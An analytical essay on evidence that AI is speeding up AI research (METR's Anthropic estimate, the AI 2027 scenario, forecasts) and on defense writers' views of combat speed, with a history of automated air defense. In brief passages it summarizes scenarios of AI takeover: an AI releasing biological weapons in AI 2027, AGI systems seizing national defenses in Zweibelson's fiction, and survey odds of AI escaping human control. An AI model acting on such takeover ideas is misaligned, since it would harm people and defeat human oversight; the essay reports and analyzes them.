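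*AI 2027* (April 2025), a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors, describes the loop month by month at a fictional company called OpenBrain. It measures the loop with a multiplier, the speed of algorithmic progress with AI help divided by the speed without it. In the story, the multiplier is 1.5 in early 2026, about 3 in early 2027 and about 50 that September. By then the company is running 300,000 copies of its best model, each thinking about 50 times as fast as a person, which is equivalent to 15 million researchers. Progress is only about 50 times as fast as it would be without AI because the company doesn't have enough chips for experiments.

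Little of the scenario is about combat. The Pentagon starts to hire OpenBrain in late 2026, but bureaucracy and procurement rules slow its use of the AI. American officials later consider attacking Chinese data centers. In the ending where the race continues, the AI releases biological weapons in 2030, and drones hunt down the survivors. Armies lose in this story because the AI has become far more capable than anyone in them, not because their decision cycles are too slow.

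### METR's measurement at Anthropic

The best public evidence on whether such a loop has begun is METR's estimate of a roughly twofold speed-up at Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company for eleven weeks. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

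METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one scale. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

Other reasonable analyses of the same scores give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR said this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make its later improvement look faster than it was, or because Anthropic tunes its models less closely to the tests than its competitors do. AP (2026) reported simply that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as quickly as a year earlier, but the estimate covers only well-specified tasks, where models are strongest.

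Mowshowitz points out that, based on public models alone, one could argue that Anthropic's progress jumped once, with the model Mythos, and otherwise continued at the old rate. In Mowshowitz's view, the unreleased models rule out that reading, and they raise the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. This matters because a feedback loop should sustain or increase the rate of progress, whereas a single discovery can improve one model and then have no further effect on the rate.

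AI progress can also accelerate for reasons unrelated to AI doing research. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several kinds of curve to four measures of AI capability and checked how well each predicted data left out of the fit. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, which Epoch attributed to reasoning models. People developed the method these models use, which is to work through a problem at length before answering.

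METR was confident that faster growth in *training* compute did not explain Anthropic's acceleration, according to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. It guessed that AI's help accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that this share is too high. A company whose researchers get faster has a strong incentive to buy more chips for experiments, separate from those it uses to train the final model. Tadepalli calculates that accounting for these extra chips brings AI's share below 50%. If one treats the share as a simple fraction of the extra speed, AI alone made Anthropic 1.8 times as fast by METR's guess and less than 1.5 times as fast by Tadepalli's calculation.

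Greenblatt's formula makes the objection more plausible. For AI's extra labor to double software progress without additional chips, labor would have to grow 3.5-fold. According to Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a gain of about that size would mean that Anthropic would be just as well off if it gave up AI entirely and its technical staff did four hours of work in every hour, meetings included. The post calls this very unlikely. The required gain is much smaller if Anthropic also has more chips, since doubling both labor and computing power doubles progress. Tadepalli's explanation still leaves a role for AI, because Anthropic might not have bought the chips without it. But part of the loop would then depend on chip factories and budgets, which can't double every few months.

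Even the evidence that Anthropic redacted to avoid helping other developers might not settle this. METR says that much of it had several plausible interpretations and that Anthropic's own researchers were uncertain how to interpret it. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic also redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders cannot check METR's finding on the question that matters most for an intelligence explosion.

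Under Anthropic's safety policy, the company crosses a threshold for "dramatic" acceleration if it observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI helped much with research, and if automation is a plausible cause. On the same day as the estimate, METR published a *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's models of July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought the threshold had plausibly been crossed already. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra wrote that Anthropic appeared to have crossed it. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and saw only the public version. On November 10, Anthropic said in an amended filing for investors that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future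 models rather than what it had observed from current ones.

Mowshowitz puts METR's result several months ahead of the *AI 2027* story, but the multiplier in *AI 2027* covers only algorithms, while METR's estimate covers everything that makes models better, including more chips. If algorithms had supplied half of Anthropic's earlier progress and chips the other half, algorithms would have had to improve three times as fast to double the overall rate of progress. The real shares are uncertain, so Anthropic could be ahead of the story or slightly behind it.

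### Google DeepMind and OpenAI

Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026) reports that Google DeepMind, by contrast, found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. The company's internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organizational investment. About 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute.

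The finding is good evidence that a company can hand most of its coding to AI without making measurably faster progress, as one would expect from Amdahl's law, though no outside group has examined DeepMind's data as METR examined Anthropic's. The finding does not refute METR's estimate, because the two companies may use AI differently and measured their progress on different scales.

Within weeks, the laboratory's head, Koray Kavukcuoglu, gave a different impression. In an interview published on November 29, he called recursive self-improvement a major factor in DeepMind's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The article uses the term for AI that helps scientists design, train, debug and improve its successors. That definition is broad enough to include a good debugging tool, so Kavukcuoglu's remark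 is compatible with a one-time boost. The October finding may no longer hold, since it predates the later Gemini 4 models, but Kavukcuoglu gave no measurement that would show a change. The rapid releases are weak evidence of one, since a company can release models more often without improving them faster.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published eleven days before the interview, measures what the company puts into AI agents and what it gets out of them. The inputs include spending on agents compared with the cost of human labor, and the outputs include experiments, lines of changed code and the company's own version of Epoch's index. OpenAI concludes that coding agents are accelerating its research but still perform unevenly. Of these measures, only the index measures how good the models are. A laboratory could run twice as many experiments and learn little more if researchers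 chose the extra ones less carefully.

### Shorter and longer forecasts

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, moved its forecasts much earlier on November 10 in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026). Every author now thinks AI that can replace the best human AI researchers will more likely than not arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development substantially. Before the update, the author with the earliest forecast gave a 50% chance of this happening before 2029. The authors now give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

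The new forecasts were based mainly on an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one laboratory, so they can't serve as independent support for METR's finding. If that speed-up turned out to come mostly from chips, the forecasts would lose much of their basis. Some of the surprise was real, though. Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, and that METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration.

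Ege Erdil was less impressed, though he did not dismiss an early intelligence explosion. In a debate that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published on November 27, Erdil gave about a 20% chance that one would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, about two years later, and a median date of 2040 for full automation. He had earlier helped produce Epoch's estimates of *r*, so he knew the growth model. Someone can accept that *r* may be above 1 and still think that full automation, which the model assumes, is many years away.

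Cotra shows how much the outcome depends on whether the acceleration compounds. If it does, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. If Anthropic's rate of progress instead stays at double the old rate for three years, the company makes six years' worth of progress at the old pace. If the rate doubles every year, to two, four and then eight times the old rate, it makes 14 years' worth. These last two paths are identical in the first year, and METR had only about a year of data.

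### Floors and feedback

In the 60-minute air strike, doubling the speed of planning saves nine and a half of the 19 minutes spent planning. The next doubling saves less than five minutes, and the one after that less than two and a half. Finishing a strike sooner also does not make the software better at planning the next one.

With automated research at *r* = 1.2, by contrast, each doubling arrives sooner than the last because each improvement speeds up work on the next. This holds only if *r* really is above 1 and AI can do all of the research. Otherwise the gain from a faster laboratory, like that from a faster headquarters, levels off once people or chips become the slowest step.

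Research also has steps that can't be done in less than a certain time, such as building a chip factory, but a laboratory can work directly on shortening some of them. AI that finds a better training method can cut the next training run from two months to 20 days, while military planning software can't make a missile fly faster.

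## What defense writers say about accelerating AI research

Defense analysts have a reputation for believing that machines will outpace people in battle while doubting that AI will speed up its own development. Few writers discuss both ideas, so this reputation is hard to check. Many write about AGI instead, but their views on AGI reveal little about whether they expect AI to accelerate AI research. Someone can consider "AGI" a useless term and still accept METR's estimate that Anthropic's models are improving twice as fast as before. Someone can also expect AI to transform armies without expecting combat decisions to become too fast for people.

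The defense trade press has begun to cover the research loop. In *'I was seriously wrong'*, published in Defense One on November 19, Croxton (2026) wrote that AI is speeding up research, "potentially creating a runaway loop". The main essays by defense scholars predate the estimate METR published that month.

### Horowitz and Kahn

Michael Horowitz ran the Pentagon's office for force development and emerging capabilities under President Biden. In a 2025 interview, ChinaTalk's *AGI and the Future of Warfare*, he called himself historically "extremely bullish" on AI for national defense. His reasons are about what he calls "precise mass" and have little to do with fast decisions. He thinks AI, better manufacturing and cheap guidance now let almost any military carry out large numbers of accurate strikes.

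The other guest, Shashank Joshi of The Economist, gave figures from Ukraine that support this. An average drone pilot hits the target perhaps 15–20% of the time, and a member of an elite unit up to 75%. Drones that guide themselves over the last stretch hit more than 80% of the time, with operators who have had about half an hour of training.

Horowitz doubts that these weapons will become the swarms that writers on hyperwar imagine. He suggests that one person might oversee about 50 of them, each steering itself over the final two kilometers. The weapons might not communicate at all, because an enemy could jam or hack the signals. They would have a great deal of autonomy, but a person would still launch the attack and have time to think about it. So his enthusiasm for military AI is not an endorsement of the tactical-speed thesis.

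Horowitz objects to two assumptions about AGI. The first is that a country either has it or does not, and gains a sudden jump in power on the day it arrives. AI might instead keep improving without any such day. He expects people to be arguing about the definition 15 years from now, because they tend to stop calling something AI once a computer can do it. The second assumption is that a technical breakthrough is the same as government adoption. He fears that American companies will lead the world while their government lags behind, and that China will get the technology later but put it to use sooner.

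He does not deny that AI could speed up science. If AGI amounted to 10,000 Einsteins who never tire, he said, it would produce many breakthroughs, perhaps including materials that hide aircraft from radar, batteries for energy weapons and better ways to find submarines. But he cautioned that nobody can predict which of these will come when.

Horowitz and Lauren Kahn turned this view into advice for Washington in *The Cost of the AGI Delusion* (Foreign Affairs, 2025). They began with the case for a race, which is that an AGI system might improve itself in several ways at once and quickly surpass people, so the country that built it first would win everything. They replied that a race needs a finish line, and researchers cannot agree on what AGI is. They also thought superintelligence was unlikely to be imminent. In their view, the best models of 2025 still had many of the faults of 2022 models,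 such as shallow reasoning and a lack of long-term memory, and GPT-5 looked like a normal advance.

Horowitz and Kahn's last argument draws on the history of electricity. Benjamin Franklin proved that lightning was electricity in 1752, but Nikola Tesla developed alternating current only in the late 1880s, and most homes didn't have power outlets until many years after that. No single country captured the benefits. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that the United States should treat competition with China as a marathon, training officials to use AI and repairing the government's data systems while still funding advanced research.

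The argument about the finish line counts against a race to AGI, but progress can accelerate without a finish line, and researchers can measure whether it is getting faster without agreeing on where it leads. The list of faults quickly became outdated. By November 2026, the best public models could complete software tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours, which is hard to do with shallow reasoning.

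The history of electricity is good evidence that armies and economies change slowly, but much weaker evidence about AI laboratories, which can use their own products as soon as they are ready. Anthropic, for example, did not need the Pentagon's cooperation to have Claude write most of its code. Horowitz and Kahn mention self-improvement when they set out the case for racing, but give no specific reason why it would fail.

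Neither of them appears to have revised this view in public. When Horowitz said in the interview that his views "could change", he was discussing whether China might attack the United States to stop it from reaching AGI first. He thought this unlikely, since China would have to be almost certain that second place was worthless, and would need to know what to hit and when. Their later work still emphasizes adoption. In February 2026 they published *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation* with the Council on Foreign Relations. A month earlier, Horowitz had contributed to a collection in which the Council's introduction described AI's next phase as "defined less by speculative breakthroughs" than by governance, adoption and competition.

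Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the Navy, takes a similar position in ChinaTalk's *Richard Danzig on AI and Cyber*. He is skeptical of AGI and even of superintelligence as concepts, but thinks a revolution in attacking and defending software is already under way. He complains that officials use AGI as an excuse for passivity, reasoning that there is little point in adapting now if everything will change later.

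### Lindsay

Jon Lindsay rejects both theses. In 2022, he and Avi Goldfarb argued that easier prediction makes human judgment more valuable. *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* (Lindsay, 2025) describes the research loop fairly. Companies already use AI to help write the next version of their AI, and the improvement might become explosive if people could leave the process entirely ("a big if!"). But Lindsay puts the chance of AGI appearing in 2027, 2030 or 2041 at "approximately zero".

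Lindsay's main reason comes from the philosopher John Haugeland, who wrote in 1979 that the trouble with AI is that computers "don't give a damn". Lindsay thinks this is still true of language models, which cannot commit themselves to anything in the social world. In combat, sensors can observe, weapons can act and AI can fill in missing data, but he thinks the judgment that guides the whole OODA loop is as much a human function as it was in the Bronze Age, because it depends on goals and values.

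This reasoning works better for war than for research. A government deciding whether a city is worth the lives that would be lost needs someone who cares about the answer. Making a training program run faster does not require caring, and AI already does it better than a skilled researcher. Choosing what to study next is closer to what Lindsay means by judgment, and METR's staff found the models' ideas for new tests useless. If people have to keep making those choices, they will limit the speed of research, but it could still go several times faster than now.

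Lindsay also sets a high bar for AGI by defining it as a single system that beats people in *all* areas. A research loop needs AI that is good at AI research, which could still be very bad at diplomacy. Lindsay says that technology cannot automate the *full* combat loop. This is compatible with a ship's defenses firing by themselves after an officer has decided what they may shoot at, as Goldfarb and Lindsay's own work allows.

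Lindsay's other arguments concern the people who predict AGI. AI companies need investors, and defense contractors can sell more if buyers fear a Chinese superintelligence. These incentives are a good reason to discount their forecasts, but not to assume that the forecasts are wrong. He also finds contradictions in a book that Henry Kissinger wrote with Eric Schmidt and others, which predicts that AI will both create order and destroy it. At most, the contradictions make the book unreliable, but they aren't evidence of whether anyone can build AGI.

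Lindsay worried less about superintelligence than about other dangers, such as governments stumbling into long wars that AI failed to win. The war in Iran, which began three months later, partly confirmed this fear.

### Lacey and Zweibelson

James Lacey, a professor at the Marine Corps War College, accepts both theses in their strongest form. In *Humanity's Last Order* (Small Wars Journal, 2026), he predicts that after 2030 AI will entirely control at least the decisive early battles of a war, and that any military that keeps humans in the loop, or even on it, will lose. Like Chen Hanghui, he writes of a "battlefield singularity", and he expects the OODA loop to shrink to microseconds.

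All this requires AGI, which Lacey expects by 2035 even on a pessimistic reading of the forecasts. AGI models would improve themselves without human help, so the time between releases would fall from months to days, then hours, then minutes, unless computing power ran short.

Lacey then combines the two theses. In his scenario, the software would improve itself as it fought, unlike the drones in Allen and Husain's story. It would analyze which attacks had worked, examine millions of alternatives and rewrite itself for the next phase. By the end of the first day, he writes, it might be "an order of magnitude better at fighting", and victory could go to the side whose software improved faster.

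The idea is plausible for cyberattacks, where software can try something and see the result almost at once. It is less plausible for drones. Software can simulate a million drone attacks in an hour, but it learns how the enemy's new decoy works only when a real drone flies out and meets one, which takes time. If it relies on simulations in the meantime, it may get better at beating the simulator than the enemy. In Ukraine the cycle of measure and countermeasure takes weeks, partly because people have to build and deliver new parts.

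Lacey also weakens his own case. He says that his predictions require AGI, but then concedes that it may never come and writes that this "would make little difference" to war planners. He argues that the American military has recorded so many exercises and tests that AI with general ability in warfare is inevitable and "may arrive before Christmas". If he is right, the prediction about combat does not depend on the research loop and needs support from evidence about military systems.

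As evidence, he cites Maven and Lavender. He says Maven made targeting five times as fast, and that adding Claude then brought another tenfold gain. Israeli officers spent 20 seconds on each of Lavender's targets. But people still ordered the American strikes, and the pressure on the Israeli officers to hurry did not come from the enemy's speed.

The claim that a military with humans in the loop "will lose" also covers only the opening battles. Lacey thinks the loser might refuse to give up, or both sides might run out of drones and missiles before either won. Soldiers would then still have to take and hold ground. People would also decide whether to start the war, and would write the "commander's intent", the instructions that guide the AI throughout. He expects these to run to tens of thousands of pages.

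He also says that 2035 falls within the Pentagon's next five-year budget cycle, but a five-year cycle starting in 2027 ends in 2031. If the pessimistic date is right, planners have somewhat longer than he says.

Ben Zweibelson wrote in 2023 that advanced AI might displace human decision-makers in war. He expects AGI within a decade or sooner. In *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 article for Marine Corps University Press, he explains the research loop with doctoral dissertations. In his example, an AI writes one good dissertation in a month. A thousand copies write a thousand, and some of their discoveries improve the AI. Eventually it produces a million in a week, then in a day, then in an hour.

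Zweibelson's example shows why copying matters, since nobody can copy a doctoral student. But it treats the number of dissertations as a measure of progress. A thousand copies with the same training may have much the same ideas, and many dissertations depend on experiments that take months. The example also leaves out how much harder each new discovery is than the last, and whether the loop speeds up depends on that.

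The article opens with a fictional history in which two AGI systems fight a war. On May 27, 2030, the American system takes control of US defenses, and within 12 hours its Chinese counterpart concludes that it is under threat and attacks. The systems are not allowed to harm people directly, so they destroy each other and, within hours, nearly all advanced technology, and nobody is sure who won. This version of the tactical-speed thesis is much more extreme than Allen and Husain's, because people lose track of the entire war, not only the fighting around one ship.

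Zweibelson sorts opinion about AI into three "tribes". "Boomers" think AI will remain a useful tool under human control, "doomers" expect it to enslave or destroy humanity, and "groomers" hope that careful preparation will lead to a paradise. These labels mix separate questions. A boomer might expect AI progress to stall, or expect it to continue and trust people to stay in charge. Horowitz belongs to neither group, since he expects AI to keep improving and worries mainly that the government will not use it.

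### Studies that take no side

Research institutes have mostly asked what governments should do if AGI comes, rather than predicting how fast AI will improve. RAND and Perry World House, an institute at the University of Pennsylvania, commissioned five papers for *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). The editors did not define AGI for the contributors or take a position on whether, when or in what form it would arrive. Horowitz, one of the editors, published his essay on the "AGI delusion" in the same month the collection came out, so he evidently thinks AGI deserves study even though he opposes racing toward it.

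The contributors disagree about the speed of the competition. Sarah Kreps thinks the dangerous period is the one before AGI, when governments do not know how close their rivals are and may miscalculate. A faster and more open race would shorten that period. Miles Brundage, who worked on policy at OpenAI, sees the race itself as the danger, because rivals cut corners on safety. He expects AI to be able to do most economically valuable computer work by 2027. If AI research accelerates, the period that worries Kreps will be shorter, but developers will have even less time for testing, which adds to Brundage's concern.

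The most important paper for the military side is James Fearon's, which argues that AGI would not overturn nuclear deterrence. A country planning to destroy all of its rival's nuclear weapons at once could never rehearse the attack under real conditions, and the rival could use decoys, move its weapons at random and disconnect its systems from outside networks. So even a country with a huge lead from AGI could not safely invade a nuclear power. Leopold Aschenbrenner had predicted nearly the opposite. Fearon's conclusion shows that someone can fully accept the research-speed thesis and still doubt that faster research would let one country dominate the others. Karl Mueller adds that leaders might start a war over AGI because they *believe* it would give a rival such power.

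RAND has since published a strategy for what it calls an uncertain path to superintelligence. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*, summarizes it as advice to keep every option open. The United States would invest in AI safety, learn to monitor the most advanced systems at home and abroad, modernize its security agencies and prepare emergency plans. Most of this would be useful whether or not progress accelerated. RAND accepts donations for its AGI work from funders who have long worried about advanced AI, including Jaan Tallinn and Open Philanthropy, but says donors have no influence over its findings.

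The Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2026) also plans for several outcomes, examining the choices governments would face in phases that range from neither the United States nor China having AGI to both having it. It describes a world that is moving toward AGI and "might eventually have it". Dividing the phases this way assumes that a country either has AGI or lacks it, an assumption Horowitz questions.

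### The positions compared

| Writer | Date | Tactical-speed thesis | Research-speed thesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horowitz, partly with Kahn | 2025 | No clear position: "extremely bullish" on military AI, chiefly because it is accurate and cheap | Doubtful: "unlikely that superintelligence is actually imminent" |
| Brundage | September 2025 | Not his subject | Expects very rapid progress, with AI able to do most computer work by 2027 |
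| Lindsay | November 2025 | Rejects: "technology cannot automate the full military OODA loop" | Rejects: chance of AGI "approximately zero" |
| Zweibelson | 2023 and February 2026 | Accepts: battlefield may become "untenable for natural-born human cognition" | Accepts: AI "folding that new knowledge back into self-improvement" |
| Lacey | August 2026 | Accepts: militaries with humans in or on the loop "will lose" | Accepts: time between releases falls to "days, hours, and finally minutes" |
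| Danzig | Undated | No clear position, but sees a "continuous revolution" in cyber operations | Skeptical of AGI and superintelligence as concepts |

Nobody in the table plainly accepts the first thesis and rejects the second. Horowitz comes closest, but he accepts that military AI is important, not that people will be too slow for combat. Lacey, Zweibelson and Lindsay give the same answer to both theses. In China, Rong and Hu also discussed fast combat and faster science together in the *PLA Daily*.

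The usual impression may come from writers who are missing from the table because they never mention AI research. Neither Allen and Husain's article on hyperwar nor Hegseth's strategy discusses AI that builds better AI. An officer who has read many articles on drone swarms and none on automated research may sound skeptical of the second thesis without having considered it.

### The steering committee and "super intelligence"

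Congress has ordered the Pentagon to consider the subject. In July 2025 Senator Mike Rounds introduced a bill (US Congress, 2025) to create an "Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee". The defense authorization act for 2026, which became law that December, adopted the idea but called the committee the Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025) gives April 1, 2026, as the deadline for setting it up and January 31, 2027, for its report to Congress.

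The committee still has to study AGI, although the term was dropped from its name. According to *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026), it must forecast how AI could develop toward AGI, study how advanced AI would affect military operations, assess rivals' pursuit of AGI and propose safeguards. Lawfare points out that the act does not define AGI. DefenseScoop (2025) lists technologies that the committee must analyze, including the most advanced models, AI agents, brain-like computing and new chip designs. The list does not name AI that does AI research, though a study of agents could easily cover it.

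The committee is supposed to be led by the deputy secretary of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who are senior but have little time for it. It has no budget or staff of its own and needs to meet only once every three months. Basumallik and colleagues calculate that it might meet three or four times before the report is due, and warn that its members could delegate the work to subordinates.

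As of June 30, 2026, no public information showed whether the Pentagon had created the committee or held a meeting. The law does not require an announcement, so the lack of one is weak evidence that the Pentagon neglected the task. Senator Jim Banks had asked the Pentagon in March for a briefing on its plans. In June, a proposed amendment on file with the House Rules Committee (2026) would have added an "AGI Preparedness Initiative" under the department's AI office.

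The schedule is slow for a subject that is mainly about speed. More than 13 months separate the act from the report. If the length of software tasks that AI can complete doubles every 3.6 months, as METR found, it grows about 13-fold in that time. Any view of AI that the committee formed at its first meeting would be well out of date by the time it reported.

Congress's interest in AGI is separate from the government's new vocabulary. In September 2026, President Trump began calling all AI "super intelligence". *'Super Intelligence'* (Croxton, 2026) described this as an attempt to rebrand AI with an existing term of art, since forecasters use "superintelligence" for AI far better than people at nearly everything. An executive order and an agreement with industry followed on September 29, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026).

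The Pentagon's chief AI office then became the "Super Intelligence Office". Military AI's *Pentagon Renames Chief AI Office the 'Super Intelligence Office'* (2026) reports the department's explanation that the office's mission had not changed. Terrill's *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon* (2026) notes that some experts called the term more aspirational than accurate. The rebranding is not evidence that officials believe the research-speed thesis, because the new term covers a chatbot that fills in forms. It will also make such evidence harder to find, since a search of Pentagon documents for "super intelligence" will turn up ordinary software.

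### A survey of 111 practitioners

Surveys can reach people who do not write essays, and the best recent one is by the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank. It questioned 111 current and former officials, officers and technical experts between April 30 and July 15, 2026. Of these, 87% had worked for the US government, with a median of ten years' service (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026, *AI and the Future of National Security*). Nearly half had served in the Defense Department (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Dozens of current, former officials see at least a 10% chance humans*).

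Among the respondents, 63% thought AGI-like systems would exist by 2032, and 80% thought they would exist by 2035. Lindsay's estimate of "approximately zero" for 2041 is therefore far from typical of this group. The median respondent gave a 33% chance that AI would be operating outside human control within ten years, although opinions varied widely.

When asked about military risks, they ranked AI "accelerating decision cycles beyond human command" first. That is close to the tactical-speed thesis, but the ranking does not show whether they expect such acceleration to be common or think the side that automates more will win. Much like Horowitz, they saw untrained staff, poor data systems and slow purchasing as the main obstacles to military AI.

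The survey's summary and key findings mention no question about whether AI will speed up AI research. The closest evidence is that respondents expected superintelligence roughly five years after AGI. That step takes months in the *AI 2027* scenario, so most respondents probably don't expect such a sudden explosion. But five years would still be quick for so large a step, and could include considerable acceleration. The survey also closed almost four months before METR published its estimate.

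The sample has limits too. The institute sought out people with relevant experience, and more than 93% had already worked on AI policy, risk or strategy. Military officers who had never thought about AGI were unlikely to be included. Even if the 111 had been a random sample, the 63% would have a margin of error of about nine percentage points. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, supported the survey.

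Nobody appears to have surveyed officers or security scholars about both theses, so we don't know how common each combination of views is. The essays show that informed people hold at least three of the four possible combinations, or something close to them, but not which is typical, because editors like bold claims and people who find both theses half right have little reason to write an article.

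The next survey could ask the same people whether, by 2035, a human will have time to approve most strikes in a war between major powers, and whether the side with more automation will usually win. It could also ask whether AI will make AI progress at least twice as fast as it would otherwise be, and whether that progress will keep speeding up. It should keep the answers to the last two questions separate, because someone who expects the pace to double once does not necessarily expect an intelligence explosion.

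## Why the two claims are received differently

Writers on war disagree about both claims, but governments have acted more on the claim about combat. Dozens of countries own weapons that can fire without waiting for a person, while the Pentagon's committee on advanced AI may never have met. A useful explanation of this difference should also predict who accepts which claim and what would change their minds.

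### Automatic air defense

Precedent is the most obvious explanation. Machines have fought faster than people for decades, but until recently nobody had measured AI speeding up AI research. If precedent persuades people, they should be surest about the kinds of combat machines already handle, and they should take the research loop more seriously now that METR has measured a speed-up.

Air defense has long been automated. *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017), from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), traces the practice to the Mark 56, which American engineers invented during the Second World War, and reports that at least 89 countries had automatic air defenses by 2017. Michael Horowitz said on the podcast episode *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth* that about 40 militaries had deployed autonomous weapons since the early 1980s. His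 figure may be lower because SIPRI also counted semi-automatic systems.

These defenses follow simple rules. The Phalanx gun's computer checks whether an object is getting closer, whether its path leads to the ship and how fast it is moving, and the gun fires only at objects within a set range of speeds. Some armored vehicles carry similar defenses against anti-tank missiles, which have even less time to work. SIPRI cites an estimate that a system that reacts in 300 milliseconds can stop a typical missile only if it was launched from at least 400 meters away. All 17 models that SIPRI examined can detect, choose and shoot at incoming missiles on their own, because nobody could approve the shot in time.

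People have therefore long been too slow for some decisions in combat. But SIPRI judged that the technology of air defense had not fundamentally changed since the Mark 56. Sorting objects by speed and direction is far easier than finding hidden troops, so decades of success in air defense are little evidence that machines will soon be able to find them.

Official policy follows the precedent closely. Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), waives its senior review for supervised close defenses. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from an American advocacy group, also cites Phalanx, Aegis and Patriot as evidence that autonomous weapons are not new. Scholars' views follow precedent less closely. Lindsay rejects the tactical-speed thesis despite this record, and Lacey and Zweibelson expected explosive AI progress before METR published its estimate.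 That estimate is only a month old, so it is too early to say whether it will persuade doubters.

Precedent can also mislead people into comparing the modest version of one claim with the extreme version of the other. Phalanx and AI that writes most of a laboratory's code already exist, while a whole war without human decisions and an intelligence explosion are still predictions. Anyone who believes in hyperwar because Phalanx exists should, by the same reasoning, believe in an intelligence explosion because Claude writes code.

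### Patriot in 2003

Experience has also taught armies to be careful with automatic weapons. The US Army's Patriot air and missile defense system has a semi-automatic mode, in which an operator must authorize each shot, and an automatic mode, in which it fires unless an operator stops it. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), an Army psychologist's account of more than 35 years' work on the system, explains that engineers adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, a defense against nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot fights much lower, in airspace full of friendly aircraft. Hawley warned about this in a 1992 paper, and more than a decade later a member of the Army's investigating team said the paper had predicted everything that happened to Patriot in Iraq.

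During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and none did any damage, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon. The batteries also shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing three crew members.

Singer described the crews as failing to override the computer, but in Hawley's account of the F-18, an officer set off the shot by using a new safeguard. After the loss of the Tornado, units put their launchers on standby so that commanders could check again before any shot. Radar interference then produced a false missile track, and the officer ordered the launchers back to ready, meaning only to prepare. The batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. There was no missile for the interceptor to hit, and it homed in on the F-18.

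Hawley counts 11 Patriot engagements, two of them mistakes, for an error rate of 18%. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in those 30 days, so Patriot shot down a friendly aircraft only about once in 20,000 flights. The two mistakes were a large share of the engagements because there were so few real missiles. If Iraq had fired 900 missiles and Patriot had still made two mistakes, the error rate would have been about 0.2%. The Defense Science Board likewise concluded that training operators to trust the software made sense for heavy missile attacks but was a poor match for this war.

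An automatic defense therefore makes the smallest share of mistakes in the kind of battle hyperwar writers imagine, where enemy weapons fill the sky. It is more dangerous on the quiet days before the battle, when almost everything on the radar is friendly.

After the second accident, the Air Force, which controlled Patriot's operations, forbade the batteries to fire without specific permission, even in self-defense. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for a crew to request permission, so in Hawley's view the order effectively took Patriot out of the war. No more missiles came, so nobody learned how much harm the delay would have done. The Defense Science Board also recommended more human oversight, but Hawley doubts that oversight works well by itself. People are bad at staying alert through a day of boredom for one minute of emergency, and with a poorly trained crew, an automated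 system is fully automatic in practice.

Armies still struggle to tell friend from enemy. *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East* (Toropin, 2026) reports that American forces shot down one of their own F-16s on December 4, and that Kuwaiti air defenses had shot down three American F-15Es in March. The article does not link any of these losses to an automatic mode.

### Invention and adoption

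Scholars of military innovation are also cautious, but because the country that invents a technology may not be the one that uses it best. Britain pioneered the aircraft carrier during the First World War, but the American and Japanese navies used it more effectively in the Second. Horowitz developed this idea into what he calls adoption-capacity theory in his 2010 book *The Diffusion of Military Power*.

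According to the theory, how a military innovation spreads depends on how much money and organizational change it requires. Its "financial intensity" is the cost of adopting it, which is lower when each unit is cheap and civilian industry already makes the underlying technology. "Organizational capital" is a force's ability to change how it trains, promotes and fights. Horowitz expects a force to have more of it if it is young, spends on experiments and defines its purpose broadly. If an innovation is expensive but fits existing habits, the rich powers adopt it and stay ahead. If it is cheap but disruptive, a newer and more flexible force may overtake them.

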